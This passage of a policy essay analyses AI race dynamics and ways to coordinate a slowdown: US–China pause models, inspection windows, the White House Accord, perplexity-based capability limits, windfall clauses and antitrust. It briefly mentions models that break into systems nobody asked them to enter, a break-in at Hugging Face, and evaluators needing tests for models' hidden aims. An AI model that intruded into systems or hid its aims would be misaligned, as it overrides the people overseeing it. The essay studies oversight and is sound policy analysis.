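If both countries pause, neither falls behind, and the pause can last longer. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, almost the same as when the leader pauses alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7%, but the leader can't pause that long alone without losing its lead. Most of the United States' gain from China's cooperation therefore comes after the first year. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both carry on until they finish, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79%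 chance of catastrophe.

Either country could cheat. If the follower secretly resumes its research, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time available for this the response window, and in the baseline it is 12 months at the start of the pause. But the pause doesn't stop either country from buying chips, and computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips from its first day and needs less time to overtake the leader. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved.

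Gan then asks how short the window can become before the agreement fails. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and it gets 1. Suppose inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months. A cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

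e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1.

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, which is one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27) = 6.89 months.

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window. If the window is any shorter, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In the baseline, the window shrinks to this length 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of inspections delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

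Gan's payoffs and inspection costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a reliable figure for planning a treaty. The direction of the result is more reliable, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. Computing power may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. For two equally advanced countries and a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula gives a limit of 12.4 months if computing power doubles every six months, and about 17 months if it doubles every nine.

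An agreement is harder to keep between countries with similar amounts of computing power. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window from the first day. If China's share of the world's chips grows, waiting to negotiate could make an agreement harder even if the gap between its models and the leading country's stays the same.

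In the model, being overtaken counts as a defeat, which may be too strict. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

The leader's threat to restart the race also has to be believable. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race against it, and no amount of inspection can deter a follower that knows this. In that version of the model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. At the baseline cost of inspections, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. An extreme danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though recognising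 the danger gives both countries a reason to agree.

### Whether the foreign race is real or a pretext

There is good evidence that the United States and China are racing. DW reports that China, once up to five years behind in the most advanced AI, is now a few months behind. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks. Michael Sulmeyer, a former American defence official whom Klare quotes, thinks China may be closer to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

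The argument that politicians and companies exaggerate the race starts with China's aims. Kyle Chan, testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not trying to reach AGI. If he is right, the United States could slow its work on the most advanced systems without giving up something China is trying to seize. China's enmity might then be well below 0.9, and a long delay would be tolerable.

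Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) questions the motives of American companies. It describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American labs have recast as theft and a threat to national security. American companies gain if their government treats cheaper competitors as a threat, but Fudan, as a Chinese university, also has reasons to defend Chinese companies.

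Chan's point about aims is stronger than the argument about motives, but it doesn't remove the danger. He was describing policymakers, and companies may be more ambitious than their government. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. A country can build dangerous systems without trying to be first, by following a few months behind the leader.

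Even if the foreign race is real, it can be a poor excuse for opposing a particular rule. In Lifland's model, even the 60- to 90-day wait would slow a country by no more than about five months. With a foreign enmity of 0.9, a country can accept that delay if it is at least four and a half months ahead, and most estimates put the American lead above that. Someone who cites China against such a rule should have to show that the lead is shorter, or that the delay would come at a dangerous time. The objection is serious against a two-year delay, even if the company raising it is thinking only of its profits.

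## What an agreement must limit, and whether it must come first

Companies or countries that agreed to restrain their race would still have to decide what to restrain. A rule could require safety work, limit speed or shrink the prize for winning. In the hotel example, a building code that requires sprinklers regulates safety work, and a law that no hotel may open before June limits speed. An agreement to divide the tour operators among all the hotels would shrink the prize.

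Each rule deals with a different step of the argument for coordination. The building code deals with step 4, because it makes rivals pay for safety too. The opening date deals with step 3, because a builder that spends the spring fitting fire doors doesn't fall behind. Dividing the tour operators deals with step 1, because opening first is no longer worth much.

If two builders are racing to open first, a building code leaves them in a hurry, so they may rush whatever it doesn't cover, such as the wiring. A fixed opening date removes the hurry, but a careless builder could spend the extra months on a bigger lobby. Similarly, a limit on the speed of AI development gives companies more time but doesn't ensure that they spend it on alignment.

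### The White House Accord

The best-known agreement between American AI companies covers safety effort and leaves speed alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. It asks each company for four layers of control:

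1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems nobody asked them to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
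4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Zuckerberg called it a start. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

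The controls address a real weakness. Duball notes that The New York Times had just reported on OpenAI emails in which executives called for faster testing of models. According to the newspaper, the company had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the break-in at Hugging Face. An independent board committee that heard from the safety team directly might have stopped this. But the costs of a team, an auditor and a committee are mostly fixed, so a rich company can pay them without losing its lead. The accord therefore consists mainly of measures that competition never prevented these companies from taking.

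Gan expects no slowdown because the accord doesn't change what a lab gains by finishing early, and because the labs in Gan's racing model give up part of any safety gain to go faster. According to the accord, it may make sense to write its measures into law later. Such a law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

The accord could have helped indirectly by letting companies see whether their rivals were holding back, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

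### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each does part of the safety work, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

In a simple version of the model, the two companies split the revenue equally and customers pay only for safety. Each company's revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and its cost is the square of the safety work it does. Without a rule, each does 0.5 units of work, since beyond that point extra work costs more than it earns. The product's safety level is 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

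Suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8, which is lower than the product's current level. The creator can then stop its own safety work and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. The creator's revenue falls to 0.8, but it no longer has any costs, so it is better off. The specialist has to do all the work and makes only 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market.

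| Rule | Creator's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must deliver 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. A stronger rule that applies to both companies raises safety and profits, because each gains from the other's work and neither could otherwise rely on the other to do more. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue, and found that weak rules still do harm across a wide range of cases.

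The result supports regulating the companies that build general-purpose models as well as those that adapt them. It doesn't show that every weak agreement between AI companies would backfire, because the creator in the model can pass its safety work to a business partner, which OpenAI can't do with a rival like Anthropic. A weak rule on rivals is more likely to disappoint in the way Gan expects the accord to.

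### Ways to limit speed

Governments could start by banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. According to ABC News, Amodei considers such a ban the most feasible agreement between the United States and its adversaries. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

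The comparison with nuclear arms control is good on motives, since both sides can keep what they most need while reducing a shared danger. It is weaker on inspection, because satellites could photograph missile silos but can't show how fast a model is improving. Negotiators therefore need to limit something that inspectors can measure.

A waiting period, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed for new models, is easy to define but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting the models' abilities instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026)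 explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

A limit on ability can erase a leader's lead, which a fixed waiting period would preserve. Suppose a leader reaches the limit two months before its rival and needs six months to prove that its safeguards are adequate. When the rival reaches the limit, it has four months to prepare its own case, and the two may pass the limit together. If every new model had to wait six months instead, the leader would remain two months ahead.

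This could be dangerous if the race resumed at full speed, because in the 2013 race model two equally capable competitors take almost no safety precautions without an agreement. The next limit would therefore have to take effect soon after the first. But limits of this kind also reward alignment research, since the first company to prove that its safeguards work can continue before its rivals. OpenAI clearly wants competition to survive, since it says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

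### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies can agree on a limit to ability only if they agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually appear in a text of n words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

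(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, a model that gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity on some agreed text. Real models predict pieces of words, and their perplexity depends on how they divide the text, so a treaty would also have to specify how to divide it.

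The measure takes little compute, and a company can calculate it repeatedly during pretraining. The company could therefore stop before crossing a limit, instead of discovering a dangerous ability in a finished model.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

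A company could game the measure simply by making its model's predictions less confident. Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. The company could flatten the predictions so that the correct word gets 1/4 but still ranks first. The perplexity would rise to 4, but the model would write exactly the same text if it always picks its top-ranked word. Inspectors could detect this trick by rescaling the predictions, but companies could look for subtler ones.

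The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. In August, OpenAI became worried about its models' hacking ability and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that a limit on perplexity would not have restricted. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, so he has an interest in which measure the industry chooses, but his objections are sound if perplexity is the only measure. A perplexity limit could still be useful alongside tests of dangerous abilities and a limit on the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

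### A long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wants a much stricter agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for his book with MIRI's Nate Soares, proposes a long international halt to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence. Under a halt, companies wouldn't need to agree on how much ability each set of safeguards allows, because nobody could move to the next level.

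The draft's notes compare the danger of even one superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". They also credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. By the draft's standard, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would have failed four times. Such a treaty would therefore need nearly every capable country to take part, or members willing to stop those that stay out.

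A halt of many years would also have to restrict chips, because as computing power grew, anyone who cheated would need less and less work to overtake everyone else. The proposal makes most sense if alignment needs far more than a year or two and no safeguard available sooner would be adequate. If alignment would take only eighteen months, countries would be accepting much more intrusion than the problem requires.

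### Shrinking the prize

Companies could also reduce what they gain by winning, instead of limiting speed. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, would reduce that gain and so lower effective enmity. If it halved a rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader two months ahead could spend eight months on safety instead of four. Those four extra months are about what a domestic rule on speed would provide with a seven-month lead over China. The clause also wouldn't require anyone to measure how fast a model is improving.

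Gan also estimates the effect of a smaller prize. If the commercial prize made up a quarter of everything the three labs stand to gain, instead of half, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The winner would have to donate two thirds of the prize to achieve the same reduction, assuming the labs place no value on the donations. If the winner instead divided the money equally among all three labs, half the prize would be enough, because losing would also become less costly.

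Reducing the prize for winning helps less when the danger is lower. In Gan's baseline, removing the contest entirely achieves 91% of the benefit of a common rule on speed, but this falls to 69% when the chance that racing causes a catastrophe is lower, at 25%. Even without a contest, each lab ignores most of the harm it might do to the others, and a windfall clause doesn't change that.

The clause is also hard to adopt late. In November, Anthropic sold shares to investors who paid for a claim on its future profits and would lose part of it under a new pledge. Companies and their founders also want influence over the technology, not just money. A promise by foreign companies to donate their profits would do little to reassure a government that fears a foreign army.

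### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow down can look like an illegal agreement to limit what they sell. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. ABC News reported that Altman would welcome federal safety standards but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

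They could both be right about different kinds of rule. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that gives certain joint work on standards a "rule of reason" review, which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. Meetings about testing standards seem easier to defend under that review than an agreement to release fewer models. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

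A private pact between the two leading companies would give them more time than either has alone, but it would also raise antitrust concerns. A law that slows every company would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. This is another reason for governments to set the limits on speed.

### The case for coordinating first

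People who favor coordination before alignment argue that alignment lacks time more than anything else. Suppose alignment needs 24 months of work in which each stage depends on the one before, and companies working at full speed will build dangerous systems in 18. No amount of money would close the six-month gap. If the companies agreed at once to work at 75% of full speed, they would take 24 months and alignment would be ready, but if they agreed later, they would have to slow down more.

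| When the slowdown starts | Progress still to come, at full speed | Time it has to fill | Highest permissible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 18 months | 24 months | 75% |
| After 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 67% |
| After 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 50% |
| After 16 months | 2 months | 8 months | 25% |

This is a strong reason to start negotiating early, especially since negotiations themselves take time. Congress has been slow even on simpler rules for AI. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the principles and legislative ideas of an earlier congressional task force "rendered obsolete" by technological progress and a lack of consensus.

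Research done in a hurry may also be wasted. Anthropic released its Opus models about two months apart in 2026, so a six-month study of one would finish three releases later. Some findings would still apply, but researchers would have to check which ones. A racing company also has reason to choose projects that produce something usable before the next release, even if a slower project would teach it more.

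Gan shows how wasted effort could make a race worse. If safety research were a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the labs would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 89%. A month of delay would remove less danger, so the labs would have less reason to wait. Gan didn't model racing as a cause of less productive safety research, so the calculation shows only what would happen if racing had that effect.

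### The case for cheaper alignment first

In Christiano's terms, an agreement helps companies pay the alignment tax, while research can reduce it. Without an agreement, a leader three months ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can do six months of safety work. If adequate safety takes 12 months, an agreement has to provide the other six.

| Time adequate safety takes | Time the leader can afford alone | Time an agreement has to add |
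|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | None |
| 4 months | 6 months | None |

If research cuts the time from 12 months to 4, it achieves everything the agreement would, with two months to spare, and without inspectors, treaties or the consent of foreign governments.

Partial success also helps, because it reduces what each party to an agreement could gain by cheating. A lab that secretly skips a common 12-month delay finishes a year ahead of its rivals, which in Gan's baseline multiplies its odds against each of them by about 2.5. If the common delay is four months, cheating multiplies its odds by about 1.35.

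But the research takes time. Suppose the leader will have a dangerous system in 12 months, and researchers need 15 months to find a way to cut the time for safety work from 12 months to 4. An agreement would then have to provide only three extra months, instead of the six it would need without the research. If the research took 18 months, both approaches would require a six-month agreement, and if it took two years, it would be better to use the agreement for the safety work itself. Reducing the time for safety work therefore removes the need for an agreement only if the research is likely to finish before the dangerous system is built.

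Nobody can be sure that safety research will succeed, and a company that discovers at the last moment that its research has failed can't negotiate a treaty in a week. Labs can also be tempted to go faster when safety is cheaper, which cancels part of the reduction in risk.

Agreements also depend on technical work to define their limits and check compliance. A rule that companies may pass a limit only with "adequate safeguards" means little until somebody can say which safeguards are adequate, and alignment researchers are most likely to find out. The dispute over perplexity shows that companies don't yet agree on how to measure even general ability. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying promises to slow down, and wants them to examine training methods as well as finished models. The evaluators will need better tests for hidden aims, and ways to tell safety research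 from capability research when both use the same chips.

Governments can agree on some limits before this technical work is complete. Inspectors can check a 60-day wait using records of when a company's staff first used a model. They can also count chips without knowing how to align the models that run on them. Simple limits block some harmless progress and miss some dangerous progress, but they can allow time to design better ones.

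### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

A pause can also come too early. Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in an open letter in March 2023 would have, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He judges any pause by asking "what would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei is probably right about experiments on models. If a month of research in 2023 taught people a quarter as much about alignment as a month does now, the six-month pause would have been worth about six weeks of today's research. In Gan's baseline, a month of research is worth the same at every stage, which would make an early pause look more useful than Amodei thinks it would have been.

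But people could have used the time for more than experiments on models. Theoretical work on what it means for a system to have a goal doesn't need a model that can hack. Governments could have trained inspectors, set up a register of chips and begun talks with China, all of which take months or years however capable the models are. In July 2026, more than three years after the letter, employees of the leading companies were still asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown.

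Companies could also have agreed in 2023 to slow down later, once their models reached a certain level of ability. That would not have delayed harmless models, and the companies would now have rules to follow. Amodei's argument is therefore a good reason to save most of a slowdown for capable models, but not to postpone the agreement. His question is still a useful test for any proposed delay, because a government that can't say what researchers will do with an extra year will struggle to defend the delay.

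### An order for each kind of cost

The argument doesn't support putting all coordination before all alignment work. A company can pay for a testing laboratory or better security today, and run a cheap filter without losing many customers. Waiting for an agreement would only waste time. When a safety measure costs enough to run that it drives customers away, a common rule on safety effort may be necessary, but companies can keep looking for a cheaper method in the meantime, as Anthropic did with its filters.

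Theoretical research and work on cheaper alignment methods and tools for inspectors should proceed alongside negotiations. All of this work takes a long time, and each part makes an agreement easier to reach or less demanding. It requires mainly money and staff, so a leading company can support much of it without holding back a model. Negotiators can ask for less if the work succeeds early, and if it fails, they will already have made some progress towards the agreement that everyone then needs.

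Coordination has to come first for one kind of safety burden, a delay longer than a company can sustain alone. If adequate safety requires a year of studying a nearly dangerous system, and the leading company can wait only six months, a rule must be in force by the time those six months run out. Otherwise the company has to release an unsafe system or let a rival overtake it. The rule need not exist before alignment research begins, but its deadline may be close. If a company will run out of time in 18 months and an agreement takes two years to negotiate, negotiations should have begun six months ago.

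Under limits like those Altman and Brockman propose, companies would alternate between coordination and alignment work. They would first agree on a limit, then do the alignment work required to pass it, and then use what they had learned to set the next one. This is more practical than solving either problem completely before starting on the other. Someone independent would have to decide when a company may pass a limit, since every company in the race wants its own safeguards to be judged good enough.
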